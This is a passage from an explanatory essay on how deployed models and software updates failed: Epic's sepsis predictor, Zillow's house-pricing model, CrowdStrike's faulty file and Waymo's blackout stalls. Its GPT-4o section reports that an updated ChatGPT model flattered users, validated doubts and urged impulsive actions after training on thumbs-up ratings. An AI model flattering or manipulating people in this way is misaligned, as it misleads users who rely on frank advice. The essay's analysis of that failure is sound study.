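The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. Most of the patients it caught were already getting antibiotics in time. It identified only 183 who were not, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. The team did not measure how many patients were harmed, so the damage is harder to quantify than a trading loss. A missed case may falsely reassure staff, and people who see seven false alarms for each true one tend to stop paying attention.

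### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Part of the gap comes from what each side counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated, since its figures were right by its own definition. But the model had learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them.

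The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and drugs, the orders go into the patient's record and the score rises, so a high score may only reflect what the doctor already suspects. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured the effect. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% using only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

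Moving the sepsis model to a new hospital can also cause distribution shift, because hospitals differ in their patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers compared nine hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems.

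The model's accuracy seems to depend on both how sepsis is defined and where the model is used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside test that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. So the model could match its developer's figures in a new hospital if the definition was similar. But *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the same version at four health systems, even with a single definition.

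A hospital's patients can also change while the model stays in the same place. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, yet alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct, and the remaining patients were sicker. Even correct alerts would have burdened nurses in those weeks, and many hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis. After Michigan's nurses complained, the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

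### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the Michigan team had chosen a low alert level, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The company also noted that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection about the alert level applies to the number of false alarms, but a higher level would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%. The objection does not apply to the AUC, which compares patients' scores without using an alert level. Identifying the 183 patients is a benefit, but a hospital has to weigh it against nearly 7,000 alerts.

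Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own past patients, which directly addresses the problem of using a model in hospitals other than those where it was developed.

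The new version is better. In a 2025 test on about 35,000 emergency visits, it had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original. In 2026, Wong and Currey's team found that it beat the old version at all four health systems, and that it kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before doctors showed suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran it at the hospital group Mass General Brigham without showing the scores to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested it at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, without first training it on local data (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

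| Test of version 2 | Hospital visits | Trained locally | AUC per visit | AUC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.85–0.94, depending on definition | 0.84 (next 8 hours, Sepsis-3) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

The two AUC columns differ because each patient receives dozens of scores, and a per-visit test usually uses only the highest. For patients who developed sepsis, the Tufts test used the highest score from the eight hours before, which left out their earlier false alarms. Staff must judge each alert as it comes, without knowing who will develop sepsis. At Tufts, there were 6 false alerts for every true one when counting by visit, but 24 when counting by prediction. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after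 the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms caused later correct alerts to be muted.

Even with local training, the model works differently at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, one of the four health systems in Wong and Currey's study had to set the alert level at 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get too many alerts. At Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases because those patients had no blood count within the first hour, and the model is unreliable without one.

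The definition of sepsis also still matters. Among the same patients at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues counted between 2,366 and 5,832 cases, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They know of only one study that suggests Epic's model might save lives. The study found fewer sepsis deaths after a hospital introduced the alerts, but Dutta and colleagues think it could easily be biased, since staff who are watching for sepsis may diagnose milder cases. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave Wong and Currey's team.

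### What Zillow tested before it bought

The property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018, starting with what Fortune (2022) calls small-scale pilots. An owner who wanted a quick sale could sell directly to its Zillow Offers service, which would renovate the house and resell it within months. By 2021, the service operated in dozens of local markets.

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said on Zillow's earnings call (2021) that the company had wanted to make its money from handling many sales, without betting on whether house prices would rise. To do that, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. It tested its forecasting on historical data and in many simulations, and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

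In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76% instead. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the recorded value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had already agreed to buy, and forecast a loss of 5% to 7% on sales that quarter.

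The final losses on the houses were smaller than Zillow had feared. The Real Deal (2022) reports an average loss of about $25,000 per house before interest, and a total loss of about $880 million for the business. House prices had risen by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021, according to Fortune (2021), and in October, Zillow (2021) described a "modest calming" of the market in which prices had not fallen.

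### When sellers choose which mistakes to accept

A company can lose money even if its price estimates are right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose that each of 100 houses will resell for $300,000 after all costs. The company's estimate is $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the rest, so its average error is zero. It offers $10,000 less than its estimate to leave room for a profit. Of the owners offered $310,000, 90% accept. Owners offered $270,000 can usually do better elsewhere, so only 10% accept.

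| | Estimate too high | Estimate too low | All houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $310,000 | $270,000 | $290,000 on average |
| Result per house bought | −$10,000 | +$30,000 | |
| If every owner accepts | 50 bought, −$500,000 | 50 bought, +$1,500,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| If 90% and 10% accept | 45 bought, −$450,000 | 5 bought, +$150,000 | −$300,000 |

The company expected to make $10,000 per house but loses $6,000. This is adverse selection, in which people with better information or other options mainly accept offers that are bad for whoever makes them. Owners know about problems such as a damp cellar or noisy neighbours, and they can compare the company's offer with what other buyers would pay.

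If *m* is the intended profit, *E* the size of the error and *q* the share of purchases on which the estimate was too high, the average result per house is

*m* + *E* × (1 − 2*q*)

With *m* at $10,000 and *E* at $20,000, the company loses money once *q* passes 75%. If the errors were only $5,000, it would make a profit even if it had overvalued every house it bought. Accuracy therefore matters more to a company that buys houses than to a website that only publishes estimates. Lowering all offers is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the owners with the lowest offers are the first to refuse.

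A test on every past house sale cannot show this adverse selection, because the company will later own only the houses whose owners accept its offers. Its own offers create the distribution shift. Barton said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow, so adverse selection could have been strong, but the figure doesn't show how strong it was. Some owners accept a low offer for the sake of speed and certainty, and Barton blamed the losses on forecasting.

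### Buying faster as price growth slowed

When a company overvalues some houses and undervalues others, the errors partly cancel out. If they are independent and every owner accepts the company's offer, errors of $20,000 average out to about $2,000 per house over 100 houses and about $200 over 10,000. A wrong forecast for the whole market is a correlated failure: it affects every house in the same direction, so the total error grows with the number of houses bought. Suppose the company plans to resell a $300,000 house in four months and assumes that prices will keep rising at 19.9% a year. It expects a gain of about $18,700. If growth slows to 5% a year, the gain is only about $4,900. The shortfall of $13,800 per house comes to $1.4 million on 100 houses and $138 million on 10,000.

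A slowdown can also make adverse selection worse. While prices are rising faster than the company expects, its offers are too low and many owners refuse them. When the market cools, the same offers are high compared with what other buyers will pay, so more owners accept. The company then buys faster just as its purchases become less profitable. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Bank of America examined more than 300 of Zillow's houses and found that the company had overpaid so heavily in some places that even a mild cooling was dangerous.

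When a company buys houses quickly, it also buys more of them before it learns whether the earlier ones sold well. In the third quarter, Zillow bought about 3,200 houses a month. At that rate, a company that learns the resale price after four months would buy nearly 13,000 more houses before it knew how the first ones had turned out. At 500 a month, it would buy 2,000. A staged release has the same weakness if the next stage begins before the results of the previous one arrive. Zillow's delays were also growing because it could not find enough workers for renovations. In mid-October it stopped signing new contracts to buy houses for the rest of the year, but it had already contracted to buy many more.

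### The model or the targets

Barton said that prices had become too hard to forecast. The pandemic had frozen the housing market and then driven prices up at an unprecedented rate, and he said it would be "naive" to assume that nothing similar would happen again. Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, agreed that "COVID broke our models", according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

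Investors who are suing Zillow blame its managers instead. According to the *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), they allege that Zillow had promised to reach 5,000 purchases a month and was falling behind its competitors, so it launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. The plan allegedly added "overlays" to the prices produced by the algorithm and Zillow's pricing analysts. The legal research site Midpage says the overlays allegedly raised prices to 4% to 8% above what the algorithm recommended. It also says that Zillow allegedly cut contractors' pay and that some refused to work, which contributed to the backlog of unrenovated houses. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) also alleges that employees repeatedly warned that the company was overpaying. These claims are unproven, and the judge has set the trial for September 2027,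 according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

If the alleged figures are right, paying 4% to 8% more, with everything else as it was in the second quarter, would have turned the 5.76% gain into roughly anything from a 1.8% gain to a 2.2% loss. Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7%. The overlays would therefore account for about a third to three quarters of the change, and slower price growth, delays and forecasting errors would account for the rest.

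Some of the overlays may have been reasonable. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the investors say that Zillow missed its buying targets in June 2021 because the algorithm had underestimated how fast prices were rising. If the algorithm's offers were 5% too low, adding 5% would have corrected them, and Zillow would have overpaid only once the market slowed. But a manager who needs more purchases has a reason to add too much and to keep adding it for too long. The overlays would also have made the earlier testing less relevant, because Zillow had tested how well it could forecast prices and was now paying more than its forecasts justified.

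The targets therefore probably deserve much of the blame, though managers would have had less reason to override an accurate model. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow had always said the business would be consistently profitable only at scale, so the company had to expand before it could know whether its forecasts would hold up.

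### What an average told a nurse and a house buyer

An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a nurse needs to know whether the patient behind an alert has sepsis. At Tufts, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per visit. It flagged 62% of the patients who developed sepsis and about 12% of those who didn't. About 33 of every 1,000 patients there develop sepsis, and the model flags about 20 of them along with 120 others, so one alert in seven is right. If the same rates held on a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, more than half of the alerts would be right. The original model's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 was even less useful to a nurse, because it did not show how often an alert would come before a doctor suspected sepsis.

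Zillow's target was also an average. Managers could have used it to see that their forecasts were failing, because the second-quarter gain of 5.76% was nearly three times the error they allowed. But the error was making Zillow money, and in the next quarter the company bought more than three times as many houses as it sold.

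## How two updates passed their tests and failed when everyone received them

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default AI model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Both updates had passed their makers' tests. CrowdStrike had not tried its file on a few machines first, though doing so would have exposed the fault almost at once. OpenAI had tried its new model on a small number of users, who liked it.

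### Program updates and content updates

CrowdStrike's product Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computers to watch for attacks. The company's program updates change the sensor's code, while its content updates change only the data that the code uses, such as the patterns of behaviour it should treat as suspicious.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), program updates went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also keep some of their machines one or two versions behind. Content updates went through an automatic check and then to all customers at once, including machines kept on an older version of the program.

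CrowdStrike had a reason to release updates quickly, since a new pattern protects nobody until it arrives. That September, its vice president Adam Meyers told a congressional committee that the company released content 10 to 12 times a day, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. The content was configuration data and not code, as the company stressed, but new data can still trigger a latent fault by making a program run code that no earlier data had reached.

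### Twenty-one inputs and twenty values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could detect attacks made through named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this feature, whose definition listed 21 inputs when the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For each input, a content file could require a particular value or use a wildcard, which accepts anything. As long as the file had a wildcard for the 21st input, the sensor did not need to read that input, so it didn't matter that the input was missing.

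| Date in 2024 | Test or use | Condition on the 21st input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 28 | Automated tests | Wildcard | Passed |
| March 5 | Stress test | Wildcard | Passed |
| March 5 | First release to customers | Wildcard | No crashes |
| April 8–24 | Three more releases | Wildcard | No crashes |
| July 19 | Automatic check of the new content | Particular value | Passed |
| July 19 | Release to customers | Particular value | Crashes |

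The automated tests were 12 fixed cases, and the person who chose their data put a wildcard in the 21st field of each. Running them more often would not have helped, just as more four-hour runs would not have exposed the Patriot's clock error. The stress test covered several operating systems and workloads, but it also never tried anything other than a wildcard in that field.

The automatic check on July 19 examined the new condition but passed the content because it relied on the definition, which wrongly listed 21 inputs. CrowdStrike never ran the new content on a sensor before release. The company said it had trusted the check, the March stress test and the earlier releases, which had all gone well.

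On customers' computers, the sensor had a list of 20 memory addresses, one for each input. The code had no check to stop it from reading past the end of the list, so when the sensor looked for the 21st input, it read whatever number came next and treated it as an address. That number did not point to valid memory, and Windows crashed.

### 78 minutes to withdraw and a week to repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, an average of about 109,000 for each of those 78 minutes. Computers that were offline throughout that period were not affected.

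The sensor ran partly in the kernel, the most trusted part of Windows, where a crash stops the whole machine instead of just one program. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies accept this risk because code in the kernel can see activity across the whole system, is harder for an attacker to switch off, and can load early enough to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do.

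Because Falcon loaded early, the repair was also slow. Many computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* therefore gave manual instructions. Someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a restricted form of Windows, and delete the faulty file, as GeekWire reported. If the disk was encrypted, they might also have to enter a recovery key. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing a million machines would take 250,000 hours of work.

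About 97% of systems had recovered by July 25, according to Forrester's *The CrowdStrike Moment Calls For A Redefinition Of Business Resilience*. CrowdStrike put the figure at about 99% by the evening of July 29, and the remaining gap of about 1% is within the normal weekly variation.

The computers Microsoft counted were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at many companies that run essential services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* notes that direct losses here mean lost revenue and extra expenses. A quarter of the companies were affected, including all six airlines, which lost an average of $143 million each. Health care companies lost $1.9 billion and banks $1.1 billion.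 These figures are rough, because Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, based them on its own monitoring and published them within five days. They also leave out smaller companies and most of the world, so the full cost was probably much higher.

A staged release would have prevented almost all of this. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the other customers would have got the new pattern an hour later. Even if the file had crashed only half of the computers that received it, a test on ten machines would have missed the fault only about once in a thousand tries. The fault would have shown up in time because the file did its damage soon after it arrived, whereas Knight Capital's faulty code did nothing until the staged release was over.

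### How the new GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains each update. The model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the result depends on each signal's weight.

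For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

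An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user asks about a poor business idea. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has weight *w*, the total score is

*w* × main signal + (1 − *w*) × user feedback

| Weight of the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
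|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The flattering answer wins once *w* falls below two thirds. If *w* starts at 0.8 and two changes each lower it by 0.1, the frank answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests on the combined model, using fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block it dealt mostly with people who want to use the model to do harm. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The results suggested that people liked the new version.

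*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. How often people returned had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote that a few of its testers found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees went further, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the staff talked about the problem but never recorded it as a reason to stop the launch. Either way, managers relied on good figures over the testers' impressions, a decision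 OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

### Three days of complaints and a one-day rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI also found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

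On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, so nobody had to visit millions of computers to fix it. But restoring the old version could not undo anything users had already done on the updated model's advice.

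The old version also had the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

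The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Most cases probably had little to do with HH, which was in full use for only a few days. But they suggest that the April update worsened an existing problem that fewer people had noticed when it was milder.

### A larger trial would have given the same answer

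A small trial would have caught the CrowdStrike fault, because a computer crash is obvious without any special measure. OpenAI's trial recorded whether users approved of the answers, and flattery tends to win approval. Suppose each version gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them about risky plans, and an answer counts as harmful if it encourages someone to go ahead with a plan they should drop.

| | Old version | New version |
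|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up on 9,800 ordinary answers | 70% | 74% |
| Thumbs up on 200 answers about risky plans | 40% | 80% |
| Thumbs up overall | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 100 |

The harm grows tenfold while the approval rate rises. With a hundred times as many users, the company would know the approval rate more precisely but still would not have counted any harmful answers.

The trial was also a poor check because it had the same bias as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake by checking its content against the definition that contained the error, which is why the content passed.

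OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A person may enjoy praise today and regret a decision weeks later, but a brief trial records only the first reaction, which may be why the public release went so differently. Once everyone had the model, people could try deliberately foolish questions and compare the answers in public, a test that a thumbs-up button doesn't provide.

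A small trial can miss rare harm even if it measures the right thing. OpenAI estimated from a later sample that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though not necessarily because of ChatGPT. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If an update raised the number to ten, nobody could tell the change from chance. To catch harm this rare before release, a company needs either a much larger trial or tests that simulate conversations with vulnerable people.

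### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check against reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with specific values and each new piece of content on a sensor. "We are now treating the content updates as code," Meyers told Congress. The company now releases content in stages too, according to SecurityWeek.

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can detect repeated crashes and automatically put the machine into safe mode, which would avoid much of the manual work needed in July 2024. Customers can also delay content updates on their most important machines or stay on a particular version.

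The changes address the causes of the outage, but the evidence that they work comes mainly from CrowdStrike. Even a year without another crash would prove little on its own. CrowdStrike releases 11 content updates a day, or about 4,000 a year, and by the rule of three, a year without a crash would still be compatible with an average of one bad update every four months. The company could give better evidence by publishing how many faulty updates it has caught in the first group of machines, a figure its anniversary post omits.

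Microsoft wants to reduce the risk by moving most security software out of the kernel, leaving only a small part there to collect data and block attacks. The rest, including the part that reads content files, could then crash and restart like an ordinary program. Microsoft planned to give security companies a first version of the necessary tools in July 2025. It also announced that its partners would have to release all security product updates gradually. CrowdStrike supports the work but argues that access to the kernel remains critical because attackers operate there too.

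Others doubted that the industry had learned much. Eileen Haggerty of the technology company NETSCOUT pointed to continuing outages at banks and large service providers, according to Euronews (2025). In one failure that year, a software flaw at SentinelOne, another security company, deleted network connections that the company's own services needed.

Gradual release can also miss faults. On November 12, 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the company traced the failure to a software change it began rolling out in July. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's test labs had missed the fault because their traffic and equipment differed from the live system's. In the live system, newer machines with more processing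 cores were affected most.

The fault appeared only under heavy load. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic to the others. For example, if ten servers are each running at 70% of capacity and three fail, the remaining seven must run at 100%. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in the affected gateway had stopped responding. A staged release would have caught this fault only if one of its stages had included a load as heavy as November's.

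### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the company's account to a good outage report, but for a "personality bug".

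Some of these remedies were overdue, since OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Other experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and that fully solving it would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

The best evidence of improvement comes from outside OpenAI. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025, and in October a team from Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. The team found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. Researchers at MIT also found it much better in simulated mental health crises. But the Stanford team found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT researchers found it weak at responding to people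 who felt addicted to chatbots. Because these studies tested a new model, they cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new release process.

A company can test a new model by replaying past conversations with it, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2026. This gives a far larger sample than a small trial and doesn't expose any users to the new model. But somebody has to decide which answers count as bad, and the method cannot show how users would have reacted to the new answers.

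The commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI began letting people choose a friendlier personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

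## How robotaxi fleets stopped all at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had hundreds of driverless cars on those streets, and many of them stopped at dark junctions to wait for instructions. Three months later, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan in one evening. A robotaxi that stops in the road can block people who have nothing to do with the company, including ambulance crews, whereas most of the harm from CrowdStrike's update fell on the organisations whose computers it crashed and on their customers.

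### A safety check from a smaller service

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo set up this check "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post it published three days after the power cut. The check had worked well in smaller outages.

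It also worked for the first five hours of this one. Waymo (2026) gave the times in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services.

| Time on December 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first lights go dark, and the cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
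| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back |

The surge began at about sunset, but the filing does not say whether darkness had anything to do with it.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA.

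There were over 1,500 long stops, about two for each car, though SFCTA also writes that this was the number of robotaxis that stalled. Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, because some cars were held up by congestion or by other drivers. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and at least three quarters of those crossings involved no long stop, even if every long stop was at a dark signal. The count does not show how long each stop lasted beyond two minutes, and Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

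### When requests outnumber answers

A simple queue shows how a check can work for hours and then fail. If *c* workers each handle *m* requests an hour, together they can handle *c* × *m*. As long as fewer requests than that arrive, the workers keep up, apart from short waits when several come together. If *r* requests arrive per hour and *r* is larger than *c* × *m*, then after *t* hours

backlog = (*r* − *c* × *m*) × *t*

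A new request waits until the workers clear the backlog, which takes backlog / (*c* × *m*) hours. The table is based on an invented example with 20 workers who each need a minute per request, so together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour.

| Requests per hour | Backlog after one hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | Almost none | Usually short |
| 1,300 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 1,500 | 300 | 15 minutes |
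| 1,800 | 600 | 30 minutes |

A rise from 1,100 to 1,300 requests an hour is only 18%, but it starts a backlog that grows until requests fall or more workers arrive. Good response times at 500 requests an hour would not have shown where the limit was, which is probably why Waymo had no warning from the smaller outages.

Stopped cars also affect the number of requests. A waiting car keeps requests down by not reaching another dark signal, but it may block other cars that then need help. If each waiting car adds a net two requests an hour, the backlog in the second row reaches about 320 after an hour instead of 100.

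Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether this feedback loop occurred in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that poor sorting of requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of workers alone would have. For instance, workers who answer requests in order of arrival may help a car in the middle of a jam while the car at the front keeps waiting.

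According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. This can be enough on an ordinary day, because cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason, which is a correlated failure even though no car has broken down. If a similar number of assistants were on duty in December and all of them had worked only on San Francisco, each would have had about 12 cars to look after.

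### Emergency crews on hold

Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that the city's emergency staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact the company's executives personally. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the hotline's slow answers on the surge in requests from its cars, the same surge that had led to the blocked streets.

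According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In its filing about a month before the hearing, Waymo had mentioned only two cars that first responders had to move, and had declined to speculate about the crews' experience. The city's account is better evidence on this point because it comes from the people who had to deal with the cars.

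Waymo did not suspend the service until nearly an hour after the surge began. Its representatives told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's forecasts for restoring electricity had also been too optimistic.

Stopping a fleet of cars is harder than stopping a trading program. Knight Capital could have ended its accident by disconnecting one router, but a robotaxi that stops can still block traffic. Smith has argued for years that pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, should not count as a safe fallback. A useful kill switch for a robotaxi has to get the car to the kerb before stopping it. If the car needs advice from a remote worker to get there, the switch depends on the same workers who are already overloaded.

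### Fewer requests or more workers

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the queue above, halving the requests shortens the backlog as much as doubling the workers, and it costs much less.

But the check was there to catch mistakes, and when a car no longer sends a request, nobody reviews its decision. Waymo argues that its cars recognise dark signals in most situations. The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because remote workers had helped with some of them. Even if none had ended in a crash, the rule of three shows that the record would still be compatible with a crash in about every 2,300 crossings. The city's supervisors wanted more staff, but Waymo would not say when it would have enough to guarantee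 quicker responses. A company that relies on people to approve the actions of its AI agents also has to choose between reducing the number of checks and hiring more people to do them.

### At least 100 cars in Wuhan

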